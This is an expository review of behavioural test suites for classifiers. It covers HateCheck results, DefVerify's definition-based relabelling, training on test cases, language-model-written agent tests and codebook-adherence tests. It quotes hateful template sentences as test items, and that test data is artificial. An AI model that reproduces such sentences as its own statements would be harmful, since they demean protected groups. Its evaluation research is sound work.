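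The sentences are also simpler than many real posts, averaging about nine words, although annotators rarely found them unnatural (23 cases were each marked unnatural by one annotator, and none by two). This simplicity makes failures easier to interpret, because difficult context can't explain why a model flags "No Muslim deserves to die". However, a model that correctly allows that sentence may still fail on a sarcastic reply with the same meaning.

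### The trivial pass

Röttger and colleagues tested four systems. Two were BERT models trained on well-known datasets of tweets from Davidson and colleagues and from Founta and colleagues. The other two were commercial services, Perspective from Google's Jigsaw unit and SiftNinja from Two Hat, in the versions available in December 2020 and January 2021. The table gives the percentage of cases each system labelled correctly.

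| Cases | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All non-hateful | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |
| Plain hate ("I hate [group]") | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Hate through negation ("[group] lives do not matter") | 85.0 | 60.7 | 96.4 | 2.9 |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
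| Hateful slurs | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Reclaimed slurs, not hateful | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Criticism that quotes hate | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Abuse of unprotected groups, such as professions | 35.5 | 59.7 | 62.9 | 98.4 |

SiftNinja scored 96.2% on negated hate because it allowed almost everything, including 97.1% of the posts that express hate through negation and 92.1% of the plain hateful ones, so its score is not evidence that it understands negation. This is a trivial pass, in which a model gives the right output for a reason unrelated to the rule under test. Perspective's 96.4% on posts like "[group] lives do not matter" is also uninformative, because Perspective flagged nearly all the posts in both negation tests and scored only 3.8% on negated hate.

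A model that gave every post the same label would average 50% across a hateful test and its harmless counterpart. On the two negation tests, the BERT models averaged 48.9% and 36.4%, Perspective 50.1% and SiftNinja 49.6%, so none of the four did noticeably better than a constant answer.

Across the whole suite, SiftNinja flagged 9.0% of the hateful cases and 13.4% of the harmless ones. Slurs seem to explain much of this odd result. It flagged half of the hateful slur cases and more than 80% of the cases with reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves or their friends. The service was described as detecting attacks based on "personal attributes or identities", but on these cases it acted more like a list of banned words.

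A model can also pass directional tests trivially. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, found that a sentiment model's average confidence in its predictions on the CheckList suite was 0.97. Suppose a tester adds the word "really" to a positive sentence and requires that the model's confidence not fall. A model that is almost certain regardless of wording will usually pass, even if it hasn't learned what intensifiers do.

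HateCheck's results also depend on its definition of hate speech. "Death to all capitalists" is labelled non-hateful because capitalists are not a protected group in that definition. The Perspective score tested was "identity attack", which its developers describe as negative or hateful comments about someone's identity, without listing which identities count. Some of the answers HateCheck counts as errors on unprotected groups may therefore be correct under Perspective's definition. Each test case is tagged by functionality, so users with a different definition can remove or relabel whole categories. Researchers have since done this to match the definitions used in several datasets.

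A failed test doesn't identify its cause, but comparing the two BERT models narrows down the possibilities. The model trained on the Davidson data was right on only 34.9% of the template cases about women, against 69% to 74% for every other group. The model trained on the Founta data had its lowest score, 37.1%, on cases about disabled people. The models share an architecture, so the difference must come from the data or the training settings.

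*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the suite to ten more languages, with 36,582 cases. Native speakers adapted the sentences instead of translating them literally and chose groups relevant to each language, such as lower-caste people for Hindi. A model trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of 84.7 on held-out Spanish tweets and 69.5 on the Spanish suite. It misclassified most negated hateful statements in all ten languages, with accuracy between 10.0% in Hindi and 43.6% in Mandarin.

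Annotators disagreed with the intended labels more often than they had in English. This time the team kept the disputed cases, because the language experts concluded that the annotators had usually failed to apply the guidelines. The experts may well be right, but the reference labels for those cases depend only on their judgement. The published data include each annotator's label, so users can exclude the disputed cases.

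### Requirements based on human eyesight

Anyone writing a test suite for text has to guess how many typos a post can contain before it is unfair to expect a classifier to label it correctly. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay et al., 2022) measured a similar limit for images, on the principle that a change to a picture should not affect a model's decision if it doesn't affect a person's.

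About 2,000 online participants saw pictures for a fifth of a second and said whether each one showed a car. The researchers altered the pictures in eight ways, including frost, blur and changes in brightness, and scored each alteration from 0 to 1 by how much visible quality it removed. They looked for the score at which people's answers became significantly worse. For artificial frost on photographs from a standard dataset, that score was 0.84, so any frosted picture with a lower score is a fair test of the model.

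They set two requirements within these limits. Correctness preservation requires a model to be at least as accurate on the altered pictures as on the originals. Prediction preservation requires its answers to stay as stable as they do when the changes are barely visible, and testing this needs no labels.

Neither correctness preservation nor prediction preservation requires the model to be accurate. In the researchers' worked example, a model that is right on a third of the original pictures and a third of the altered ones satisfies correctness preservation. A model that labelled every picture "car" would satisfy prediction preservation, because its predictions would never change. A team therefore also needs to set a minimum accuracy on the original pictures.

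None of the 13 models tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but some failed despite only a small drop in accuracy. ResNet50, a standard image model, was 99.5% accurate on original photographs and 99.1% accurate on noisy ones. Because of the margin of error, it could have passed only by scoring about one percentage point higher on the noisy photographs than on the originals, which would have required an accuracy above 100%. Other drops were large enough to matter. The accuracy of one model for low-resolution images fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed.

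Human eyesight justifies a limit on how difficult the tests can be, but the definition of a car came from the dataset's list of categories. A model could pass every frost test and still apply the wrong rule to pickup trucks.

### Training on the tests

The obvious way to fix a weakness found by a suite is to train the model on similar cases. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) tested this in *Checking HateCheck* by training BERT models on part of the HateCheck suite and testing them on the rest. When the training cases covered every functionality, the models did far better on the suite than models trained only on tweets.

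The researchers then withheld parts of the suite from training. Accuracy still improved on a withheld functionality, such as negated hate, if other tests of the same class stayed in the training data. But when the researchers withheld a whole class, such as all the negation tests, accuracy on it did not improve. The models' macro F1 on ordinary tweets from the Davidson and Founta datasets fell significantly.

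Extra training on HateCheck examples caused a model to misclassify a harmless tweet, a request for a scholarship written with spaces between the letters. The model gave a 98.5% probability that the tweet was harmless before the training and 1.4% afterwards. HateCheck includes hateful posts with spaced-out letters, to test whether models recognise disguised hate, but no harmless posts written that way, so the model learned to treat the spacing itself as a sign of hate. Adding harmless contrast cases with the same spacing would probably have prevented this.

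Another change involved a group outside the seven in the suite. The classifier's probability that a tweet calling men disgusting was hateful rose from 21% to 98%, although none of the training cases concerned men. The researchers count this as an improvement because the tweet's reference label was "hateful". It would be a new error under a definition that excludes men as targets, like that of the Dynamically Generated Hate Speech dataset.

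In their 2023 study, Luz de Araujo and Roth repeated the experiment with CheckList suites for three other tasks. The worst result came from reading comprehension, in which a model finds the answer to a question in a passage. After further training on the suite alone, the share of ordinary questions that the model answered exactly fell from 84.6% to 3.8%. Going by their published scores, its pass rate on the suite rose from 56% to roughly 90%, so a team that checked only the suite would have missed the decline.

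Mixing ordinary examples with the suite during training prevented the collapse and brought accuracy on ordinary questions to 85.5%, but it did not make the model better at classes of test it had never seen. The researchers combined ordinary accuracy and the pass rate on withheld classes of test into one score out of 100. The model with mixed training scored 64.4, against 67.6 for a model that had never trained on the suite. In sentiment analysis, mixed training raised the same score from 72.9 to 80.1. Because the gain depends on the task, a team that trains on its tests should keep entire classes of test out of training to check whether the model improves on them.

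Developers have also used contrast pairs as training data from the start. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier that screens requests to language models under a written policy with 46 sections and 2,940 subcategories. For every harmful subcategory, the developers generated harmless requests with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intention, so that a word such as "malware" would not be enough to decide the label. The smaller of two versions reached an average F1 of 90.9 on seven public benchmarks, higher than any other open model in the comparison, including some over 30 times its size.

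That score doesn't directly measure agreement with the 46-section policy, because each benchmark has its own labels. The developers reviewed the remaining errors and attributed most of the apparently missed harmful requests to wrong benchmark labels. In some of those cases, the benchmark may use a different definition of a harmful request.

Some researchers convert the tests into written instructions instead of training on the cases. *Functionality learning through specification instructions* (2023) pairs HateCheck's functionalities with rules for a language model, but some of the rules differ from the tests, so a model that followed them exactly could fail HateCheck. HateCheck requires a model to allow criticism that quotes hate speech, while the corresponding instruction allows criticism only if the sentence "does not contain the hate speech itself". The instruction for hate expressed through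 negation lists race, ethnicity, sexual orientation and disability but omits religion and gender, although the suite's cases target Muslims and women.

### Suites written by language models, and tests for agents

Language models now write tests, many of them for agents, which are systems that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as looking up an account and then cancelling an order. A classifier produces one output for each input, so a tester can only check that output. Two agents, however, can reach the same result through different actions. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, give the example of two negotiators who win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. A score for the discount can't distinguish them, even if the instructions forbid threats. Cherep, Singh and Maes argue that agents need tests of the actions themselves. They cite as a precedent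 CheckList, which was developed for systems that mostly map one input to one output.

*Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (Rehan, 2026) applied CheckList's three test types to this problem. An engineer specifies the agent's tools, rules and decision tree, and a language model converts the specification into tests. For each final branch of the tree, the model writes a minimum functionality test. It also rephrases the user's message to make an invariance test, and writes two messages that differ in a single condition to make a directional test. The tests check the agent's actions, such as whether it verified a customer's identity before cancelling an order. The model may include an expected result only if it can cite the clause of the specification that requires it.

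A second copy of the model then edits the agent's prompt until it passes the tests. To see whether the prompt merely fits those tests, Rehan hid between 30% and 60% of them from the second copy. In 12 runs on four original specifications, 11 prompts passed every visible test and, on average, 97% of the hidden ones. Rehan then changed the specifications, for instance by adding a tool or a stricter rule. In 12 runs on the changed specifications, only seven prompts passed every visible test, and they passed 78% of the hidden ones.

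The method also tests the suite itself, using what software engineers call mutation testing. A third copy rewrites the finished prompt to break a particular rule, such as the identity check, and the altered agent should then fail the suite. For the original specifications, the suites caught between 86% and 100% of these planted faults on average. One suite missed an agent that invented figures. Mutation testing would work for hate speech suites too. A team could instruct a model to ignore attacks on disabled people and check that at least one test fails.

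These experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for every role. If the model misreads a clause when writing the tests, it may misread it the same way when writing the prompt, and the agent will then pass. An ambiguous clause can also produce contradictory tests. When a user asks a data agent about "top customers", one test might require a clarifying question and another an immediate answer, and no prompt can satisfy both. Two of the failed runs had conflicting tests. Such conflicts are inconvenient for automation but useful to the engineer, because they reveal an ambiguity in the specification.

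Rehan also found that the model avoided writing truly hostile or profane messages, even for tests of how an agent handles abuse, and concluded that people still need to supply such messages. More than two thirds of the sentences in HateCheck are hateful.

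## Test cases labelled by the task's own definition

Users who relabel HateCheck's cases to fit another definition of hate speech need a consistent way to decide which labels to change. Khurana and colleagues designed DefVerify for this purpose. They split a dataset's definition into aspects, tag each test case with the aspects it involves, and compare the tags with the definition to derive the required label. They then train a model on the dataset and check which aspects of the definition it follows. If the model departs from the definition, they search the training data for a cause.

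### Five questions about a definition

DefVerify takes its aspects from the framework in *Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022), which draws on law and social science for five questions that a definition of hate speech should address.

1. Which groups count as targets? Belgian law includes groups who share a language, and Dutch law does not.
2. Can dominant groups, such as men or white people in Western countries, be targets? The answer can be yes, no, or only in severe cases such as calls for violence.
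3. Does it matter who is speaking? A definition may exempt people who reclaim a slur against their own group, or give artists and politicians more freedom.
4. How does the text refer to the group? It may use a slur, a stereotype or a group characteristic, which includes the group's name. "They should lock you up!" is threatening, but it becomes hate speech only if something in the text, such as a slur, links the threat to a group.
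5. What could the text lead to? Most definitions cover incitement to violence and hatred. Some add incitement to discrimination, or insults to a group.

Whoever writes the definition decides how to answer the framework's questions. A researcher who wants to learn what annotators think can leave a question open on purpose, but many open questions look like oversights. Of the 20 English datasets in the paper's overview, 18 specify target groups, but 15 don't address dominance and none addresses the speaker. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) uses the questions before any data collection. Its example definition covers only hate based on sexual orientation, excludes dominant groups, and requires both an explicit reference to the group and an insult or incitement.

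The answers can also depend on each other. *Hate Speech Criteria* turns Dutch criminal law into a series of questions for annotators. The law covers incitement to violence, hatred or discrimination on grounds that include race, religion and gender. It also covers insults to a group, except insults based on gender. A post that calls women stupid is therefore not hate speech under this definition, but a post that calls for violence against women is. An annotator who checked only whether the group and the consequence were each on a list would wrongly label the first post as hate speech.

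*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) divides the concept more finely, into 14 elements. A longer list can record more differences between definitions, but each added element needs its own test cases.

### From the marks to a required label

DefVerify drops the question about the speaker, because neither the datasets nor the test cases record who wrote a text. It breaks the other four questions into nine aspects and marks each one as included, explicitly excluded or unmentioned.

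The Dynamically Generated Hate Speech dataset (DGHS), for example, defines hate as abuse that targets group characteristics such as religion or gender, and then describes several types. One type is content that demeans or insults a group, so group insults are marked "included". So is incitement to violence, which falls under another type, threatening language. The description never mentions calls for discrimination, so they are marked "unmentioned". DGHS also gives annotators a list of 29 identities to focus on and rules out dominant groups such as men, so abuse of dominant groups is marked "excluded".

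The table gives the marks for all six datasets in the study. MHSC is the Measuring Hate Speech corpus.

| Dataset | Included | Excluded | Unmentioned | Required label for an attack on men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGHS | Target groups, violence, hatred, group insult, stereotypes, group characteristics, slurs | Dominant groups | Discrimination | Not hateful |
| Talat and Hovy | Same as DGHS | Dominant groups | Discrimination | Not hateful |
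| MHSC | Target groups, dominant groups, discrimination, violence, hatred, group characteristics | None | Group insult, stereotypes, slurs | Hateful |
| HateXplain | Target groups, dominant groups | None | The other seven | Hateful |
| Founta | Target groups, hatred, group insult | None | The other six | None |
| Davidson | Violence, hatred, group insult | None | The other six | None |

Of the 54 marks, 24 are "unmentioned". Khurana and colleagues set no expectation for these aspects, because annotators may have decided them differently or the data may contain hardly any examples. The one exception is group characteristics, which they expect every model to handle because they assume that all the definitions require some reference to a group.

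The sentence "Men are the absolute worst." targets people by gender, targets a dominant group, names that group, and incites hatred. The DGHS definition excludes dominant groups, which is enough to make the sentence non-hateful. The MHSC definition includes all four aspects, so the sentence is hateful. The Founta definition includes gender and incitement to hatred but doesn't address dominance, so neither label would be a mistake.

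If "women" replaces "men", the question of dominance no longer arises, and the sentence is hateful under every definition except Davidson's. That definition names no target groups, so it requires no particular label. The two sentences are therefore a contrast pair for DGHS and an invariance test for MHSC.

### Adapting HateCheck

The test cases come from HateCheck. Khurana and colleagues first removed the tests with deliberate misspellings, which measure whether a model can read disguised hate rather than which definition it follows. This left 2,968 of the 3,728 cases. All 760 removed cases were hateful, so the hateful share fell from 69% to 61%.

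They then tagged each remaining case by target group, dominance, type of reference and possible consequence. For example, "I hate" followed by a slur against women has the tags gender, non-dominant, slur and incitement to hatred. Some tags required a convention: "I dislike" followed by a group's name does not count as a group insult, because it describes the writer's feelings. Threats of violence also express hatred, but they get only the violence tag so that the two consequences can be scored separately.

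HateCheck had no attacks on dominant groups, so the researchers added cases about men and white people. These cases are just as necessary for datasets whose definitions of hate speech exclude those groups, because no other cases would show whether a model wrongly flags attacks on men.

Khurana and colleagues also added a third class, "offensive". The Davidson and HateXplain datasets separate offensive posts from hateful ones, and Founta has a similar "abusive" class. To fill the new class, they moved in 165 of HateCheck's non-hateful cases, which contain swearing or insults to individuals, and wrote 120 more. The paper gives the size of the class as 265 in one place and 285 in another; the correct sum is 285.

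### What the six classifiers did

Khurana and colleagues fine-tuned two language models on each dataset, with five random seeds each. The models were RoBERTa, a widely used successor to BERT, and fBERT, a version of BERT for offensive language. The researchers expected at least 80% accuracy on the aspects that a definition includes, because HateCheck's sentences are simple.

On held-out posts from their own datasets, the models reached macro F1 scores between about 0.68 and 0.83, and those trained on DGHS and on Talat and Hovy scored highest. One DGHS run scored 0.35, roughly what a model would get by labelling every post hateful. For most datasets, the models did much worse on the test cases.

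The DGHS models followed their definition most closely and did well on most aspects of it. The definition does not count attacks on men or white people as hateful. The models correctly labelled attacks on men as not hateful, but they labelled attacks on white people as hateful.

The Talat and Hovy models were tested on the same nine criteria and did badly on most of those included. They usually labelled attacks based on gender or nationality as neither sexist nor racist. They labelled most attacks based on race as sexist. This counts as an error because the dataset has separate classes for racism and sexism, but a moderation team that removes both kinds of post would count it as a success.

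The MHSC models missed much of the hate against their target groups, including dominant groups, which their definition explicitly covers. Of the consequences in their definition, they handled only incitement to violence well. The Davidson models also handled violence as expected but were mediocre on incitement to hatred and on group insults. The Founta models had middling scores on the two consequences in their definition. They recognised hate based on gender, religion and sexual orientation, but they also flagged many harmless sentences about the same groups. The HateXplain models missed most hateful cases, whether or not their definition mentioned the aspect being tested.

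A model trained with a third class, "offensive", is at a disadvantage in a two-class test because labelling a hateful sentence "offensive" counts as an error. When the researchers removed that class and retrained the models, accuracy rose on most aspects. The three-class models also did poorly on the 285 offensive cases. The Davidson models labelled about half of them as offensive and the Founta models about 60%, while the HateXplain models labelled roughly three quarters of them as normal.

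Khurana and colleagues conclude from the drop in performance between held-out posts and test cases that the models learned the data but not the intended aspects. The drop alone doesn't establish this, because short constructed sentences differ from tweets in style as well as content. Differences within the suite are better evidence, because the test sentences all have much the same style. The Davidson models recognised threats of violence far more reliably than group insults, although their definition covers both.

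### Similar definitions did not transfer better

If models followed their definitions, a model trained on one dataset should do relatively well on another dataset with a similar definition. Khurana and colleagues tested each fBERT model on the other five datasets. Because the datasets' classes differ, they measured only the percentage of hateful posts that the model labelled as hateful.

| Trained on | DGHS | Talat and Hovy | MHSC | HateXplain | Founta | Davidson |
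|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGHS | – | 67 | 75 | 95 | 68 | 90 |
| Talat and Hovy | 6.9 | – | 40 | 16 | 22 | 49 |
| MHSC | 20 | 4.5 | – | 52 | 11 | 54 |
| HateXplain | 20 | 0.5 | 25 | – | 3.2 | 23 |
| Founta | 41 | 11 | 36 | 60 | – | 47 |
| Davidson | 26 | 2.8 | 35 | 53 | 11 | – |

DGHS and the Talat and Hovy dataset have identical marks, but each model scored lowest on the other's dataset. The Talat and Hovy model found only 6.9% of the hateful posts in DGHS, and the DGHS model found 67% of those in the Talat and Hovy dataset. This is partly because DGHS covers more target groups, such as disabled people. The marks don't show this difference because they record only that a definition names some groups. But the Founta definition takes much of its wording from Davidson's, and the Davidson model still found only 11% of Founta's hateful posts, compared with 53% of HateXplain's.

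The scores depend far more on the training and test sets than on how similar the definitions are. The DGHS model did best on every other dataset. Every other model found at most 11% of the hateful tweets in the Talat and Hovy dataset, many of which concern women and football. A written definition is therefore a poor guide for a team choosing a training set for its own task.

These percentages do not count false alarms, so a model that labelled every post hateful would score 100 in every column. The table therefore favours models that flag many posts as hateful. Of the six datasets, DGHS has the highest share of hateful examples, at 54%, while Founta has 5% and Davidson has 6%.

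### What a correct exclusion proves

The Talat and Hovy models correctly labelled attacks on men, white people, gay people and disabled people as neither racist nor sexist. But they also failed to flag most attacks based on gender and nationality, which the definition includes. They may fail to recognise most hate in sentences of this kind, rather than having learned that disabled people lie outside the definition. Their correct labels are therefore a trivial pass, like SiftNinja's on negated hate.

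A fairer score would pair each sentence about an excluded group with the same sentence about an included group, and count the pair as passed only if the model labels both correctly. Suppose the definition covers attacks on women but not on men, and a model flags 20% of attacks on women and 10% of the same attacks on men. Its accuracy on the sentences about men is 90%, but it can pass at most 20% of the pairs. HateCheck's templates make such pairs easy to produce. The DGHS result for men is more convincing than any of the Talat and Hovy results, because the DGHS models did flag attacks on the groups that their definition includes.

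Even then, the pairs can't show whether the model learned an exclusion or just saw few attacks on men in training. Either kind of model may work equally well for now if the team only wants such posts left alone. But the two could behave differently when users adopt new words for the excluded group, or when the team retrains on a larger dataset.

The expectation of 80% is a judgement too. The researchers give it as an example of good performance on simple sentences, and do not derive it from the harm errors cause or from human accuracy. A company might reasonably want 95% on sentences like "I hate women". Small groups of cases also make it hard to tell whether a classifier meets the expectation. With 80 independent cases and an observed accuracy of 80%, the 95% margin of error is about ±9 percentage points, and cases from shared templates would widen it.

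The scores also don't isolate individual aspects, because every sentence has several tags. If a model does not recognise a particular slur against women, its accuracy falls for gender, slurs and incitement to hatred. To find which aspect caused the failure, a tester has to compare sentences that differ in only one tag.

### Splitting a definition takes interpretation

Two careful readers could assign these marks differently. *Hate Speech Criteria* lists stereotypes and slurs as the explicit references in the Talat and Hovy definition, while DefVerify, which shares three of its authors, adds group characteristics. For MHSC, the DefVerify paper marks slurs and stereotypes as unmentioned in its overview, but in its appendix the model is expected to capture them. The paper also has a rule that a definition covering discrimination covers group insults, yet it marks group insults as "unmentioned"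 for MHSC, which includes discrimination.

Test cases are especially hard to label when the definition doesn't mention the targeted group. HateXplain's list of target groups omits disability, and Khurana and colleagues leave open whether the model should label attacks on disabled people as hateful. The Talat and Hovy definition doesn't mention disability either, but Khurana and colleagues expect the model trained on that dataset to label such attacks as non-hateful, because the dataset focuses on racism and sexism. They also expect that model to recognise hate based on religion and nationality, partly because they saw such posts in the data. This makes the test less independent of the dataset, since expectations based on the labels can't reveal that the labels depart from the definition.

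The correct label for a test case can also depend on how much of the task's documentation someone reads. DGHS's one-sentence definition lists gender as a protected characteristic but doesn't settle whether men are protected. The longer description and guidelines exclude men. DGHS was the only one of the six datasets with public annotation guidelines, so for the others the researchers had to rely on the definition in the original paper. If annotators for another dataset received fuller instructions, a model could follow those instructions exactly and still appear to depart from the definition.

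The researchers describe DefVerify as a first step for users who have only public information and little time. They chose simple test sentences to find out whether a model can recognise at least the plainest hate, and used two models to reduce the chance that a result reflects one model's quirks. They also argue that the scores on held-out posts rule out faulty training as the explanation for the failures. These are fair reasons to trust the failures as evidence, since a model that misses "I hate women" is unlikely to follow a policy against hatred of women in harder cases. They are weaker reasons to trust the passes, because a model can succeed on simple sentences and still fail on real posts.

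### The best dataset and the test have authors in common

Bertie Vidgen and Zeerak Talat helped create both DGHS and HateCheck. Some of DGHS's success could therefore come from a shared idea of what hate speech looks like, or from similar example sentences. Annotators wrote the DGHS posts themselves, many as contrasting versions of one another meant to fool a classifier. HateCheck also relies on contrasts between invented sentences.

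Khurana and colleagues reply that only 0.05% of DGHS matches HateCheck, a figure from the DGHS paper, which still advises caution. That is about 20 of 41,255 examples, too few for memorisation to explain the result. They also point to the transfer results, in which DGHS did best on datasets unrelated to HateCheck. They suggest that the size of DGHS, its class balance and its contrasting examples explain the advantage.

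The count of matches doesn't measure similarity of style or judgement, which can exist without shared sentences. The transfer results are stronger evidence, but they don't cover false alarms. The DGHS models labelled between 81% and 96% of the offensive cases as non-hateful, depending on the base model, so they weren't flagging everything unpleasant. Shared authorship also doesn't guarantee a good score, because Talat co-created the Talat and Hovy dataset too, and the models trained on it did poorly. Most likely, DGHS is a good training set whose score on HateCheck somewhat overstates how good it is. Testing the models on a diagnostic set made by people unconnected with either project could show by how much.

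### Relabelling in later work

Several student theses have since built on the adapted test suite. DefVerify's authors supervised all of them, so the theses extend the method but are not independent replications.

*The Alignment of Large Language Models' Responses to Subjective Variations* (Bunovska, 2026) used the suite to test language models that read a definition in their prompt. The six definitions were the criminal laws of Bulgaria and Croatia, the policies of Meta and Reddit, and two texts written with the Hate Speech Criteria. Three people independently marked the parts of each definition, then agreed on one set of marks. Bunovska relabelled all 3,634 cases for each definition under a fixed rule that a case is hateful only if its target group, type of reference and consequence all fall under the definition and no exclusion applies.

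The choice of definition changes many of the labels. Bunovska's published scores imply that about 2,280 cases are hateful under the Croatian law but only about 1,000 under the Bulgarian one, which does not list gender, disability or sexual orientation. The same set of answers from a model called Flan-T5, prompted without any definition, got an F1 score of 0.86 against the Croatian labels and 0.52 against the Bulgarian ones.

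Unlike DefVerify, Bunovska's rule ignores any aspect that a definition doesn't mention. An attack on men is therefore hateful under the Croatian law, which doesn't address dominance. Reddit's policy has the same marks as the Croatian law except that it excludes dominant groups, and it makes about 470 fewer cases hateful. So about 470 of the Croatian labels depend on how Bunovska interpreted the law's omission of dominance, and DefVerify would set no expectation for those cases.

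One test case is the sentence "Men are a pest", which is hateful under the Croatian law and Meta's policy and non-hateful under the other four definitions. Qwen2.5-3B called it hateful under all six definitions, so it was right twice. Flan-T5 changed its answer with the definition and was right five times, with its only error under Meta's policy. But Bunovska chose this example from cases in which a definition had corrected Flan-T5's answer, so it overstates how well that model follows definitions in general.

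Dragomir (2026), in *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, tried seven definitions without relabelling the cases. The accuracy of the language model LLaMA 3-8B stayed between 84% and 86% whichever definition was in the prompt. The model may have hardly responded to the definitions, which would not have lowered its accuracy because the labels were fixed. Four of the seven definitions are also among Bunovska's six, and one of those four, written with the Hate Speech Criteria, explicitly excludes gender. With this definition in the prompt, LLaMA missed only 96 of the 2,563 cases labelled "hateful". Hundreds of those 2,563 cases attack women or trans people, so the model must have still flagged most of them despite the definition, and each one counted as a correct answer.

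In *Modeling Offensive Language as a Distinct Class for Hate Speech Detection*, Kim (2025) corrected errors in the test cases from HateCheck and an existing extension, apparently DefVerify's, and sorted them into hateful, offensive and clean. Kim also found that a model trained without offensive examples performs well on hateful and clean posts, but its performance collapses when offensive posts are included. The gains that Khurana and colleagues saw after removing the offensive class may therefore not hold on a real platform, where offensive posts are common.

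### Applying the method to another task

Khurana and colleagues say the idea can apply to other tasks, though they tested it only on English hate speech. A researcher who codes protests, for example, would first need a list of aspects. Halterman and Keith's comparison of codebooks supplies several, including strikes, violence by protesters and the number of people involved. If two codebooks differ on an aspect the list omits, the test cannot detect whether a model follows that part of either one.

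The researcher would then need simple cases with tags, and there may be no equivalent of HateCheck to start from. "Two hundred nurses walked out of a hospital over pay" describes a strike. It is a protest under ACE's definition but not under ACLED's, which excludes strikes unless a demonstration accompanies them. Adding "and marched to the town hall" makes it a protest under both. The two sentences are therefore a contrast pair for ACLED, but the label should not change for ACE. The researcher can easily test numerical limits in the same way. ACLED requires at least three people, so the researcher can write one event with two demonstrators and another with three.

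The researcher also has to decide how the marks combine into a label, including exceptions like the Dutch rule on insults based on gender, and what to do when an aspect is unmentioned. Other people should then label a sample of the cases from the definition alone, to check that the rule gives the same labels as readers of the codebook would. Real news reports are longer and often leave out details such as the number of demonstrators, so the researcher would also need some real articles with the same tags to test whether success on the short sentences carries over to them.

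## Experiments that change the definition given to a language model

A large language model's prompt can include the task definition along with the text to label, so an experimenter can change the definition without new labels or training. If the text and the rest of the prompt stay the same, any difference between the outputs comes from rewriting the definition, apart from the random variation that some models show across runs of the same prompt.

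Halterman and Keith raise the concern that a language model may label reports by the ordinary meaning of "protest" instead of the codebook definition in its prompt. Experiments can test this by changing the definition so that it conflicts with the ordinary meaning, since the two otherwise give the same label for most reports. Definition adherence is how often the model's labels then match the supplied definition.

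### Seven tests for a codebook

Halterman and Keith designed seven behavioural tests for models that read a codebook.

1. Legal labels: the model must answer with a label from the codebook.
2. Definition recovery: given a definition copied from the codebook, the model must return its label.
3. Example recovery: the model must do the same for examples copied from the codebook.
4. Order: the model's labels must stay the same when the experimenter reverses or shuffles the categories.
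5. Exclusion: the model must apply a newly added exception, but only where it holds.
6. Generic labels: the experimenter replaces names such as "riot" with LABEL_1, LABEL_2 and so on, and the model must still sort texts by definition.
7. Swapped labels: the experimenter gives each definition the name of a different category, and the model must return the name that now goes with the right definition.

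The first four tests need no hand-labelled documents, so a researcher can run them before paying annotators. Halterman and Keith tried all seven tests on BFRS, a dataset that sorts news reports about political violence in Pakistan into 12 categories. They started with four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Three did well on tests 1 to 3, so they could at least find a definition in a long prompt. All four changed some of their labels when the order of the categories changed.

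A model can fail the order test without losing any accuracy. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) ran the test on reports of political interactions, with 15 categories such as "threaten", "protest" and "aid". Reversing the order of the entries in the most detailed codebook changed 21.2% of labels on average across four models, but average accuracy only moved from 61.9% to 62.5%. A researcher using these labels to find protests would get a different list from each run.

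The exclusion test uses a rule that no model could have learned in training. The experimenter adds the note "This category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant" to a category's entry, and the sentence "And we also support elephants" to the document. Each addition can be present or absent, giving four combinations, and the category stops applying only when both are present.

A model gets three of the four answers right if it ignores the note, if it rejects the category whenever it sees the word "elephant", or if it rejects the category whenever the note is in the codebook. Halterman and Keith therefore require correct answers to all four. The two models they tested did poorly, but some of those failures may be ordinary mistakes, since a model also fails if it mislabels the unaltered document.

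The last two tests measure how much a model relies on category names. Both models did worse with generic names and with swapped names than with the originals. The generic test is harder to interpret, because a name can carry useful information that the definition omits, and even a careful reader would do worse without it. In the swapped test, relying on the name leads to a particular wrong answer.

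Other results also suggested that label names served as a shortcut. Halterman and Keith first removed the clarifications and examples from the BFRS codebook. When they then removed the definitions too, leaving only the label names, Mistral-7B's F1 rose. The same model labelled one report a "rally", apparently because the word was in the first sentence, although the text met the definition of a demonstration. It also classified a sentence about education funding as support for welfare, although the welfare entry excludes education.

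These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are small by present standards, so their scores are now mostly of historical interest. The tests work with any model that can take a codebook as input.

### Reassigning definitions to other labels

The swapped label test shows that a model failed to follow the definitions, but not what it did instead. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, turned it into an audit that counts the alternatives. Let *ℓ*(*j*) be the label of category *j* and *d*(*j*) its definition. The reassigned codebook is

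{ (*ℓ*(π(*j*)), *d*(*j*)) : *j* = 1, …, *J* }, with π(*j*) ≠ *j* for every *j*.

Here π is a rearrangement of the category numbers in which no number keeps its place, so no definition keeps its own label.

Suppose the categories are protest (1), strike (2) and riot (3), and let π(1) = 2, π(2) = 3 and π(3) = 1. The definition of a protest now has the label STRIKE, the definition of a strike has RIOT, and the definition of a riot has PROTEST. A report that two hundred nurses walked out over pay meets the definition of a strike, so the correct answer under the reassigned codebook is RIOT. A model that answers STRIKE has kept the original mapping, and one that answers PROTEST has followed neither mapping.

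Mishra and colleagues tried ten random rearrangements on 1,000 documents from each of three collections: American protest reports from the Crowd Counting Consortium (CCC), the BFRS reports, and sentences from party manifestos. The table gives Mistral-7B's average results in percent. The last column shows how often a model picking labels at random would match the reassigned definition.

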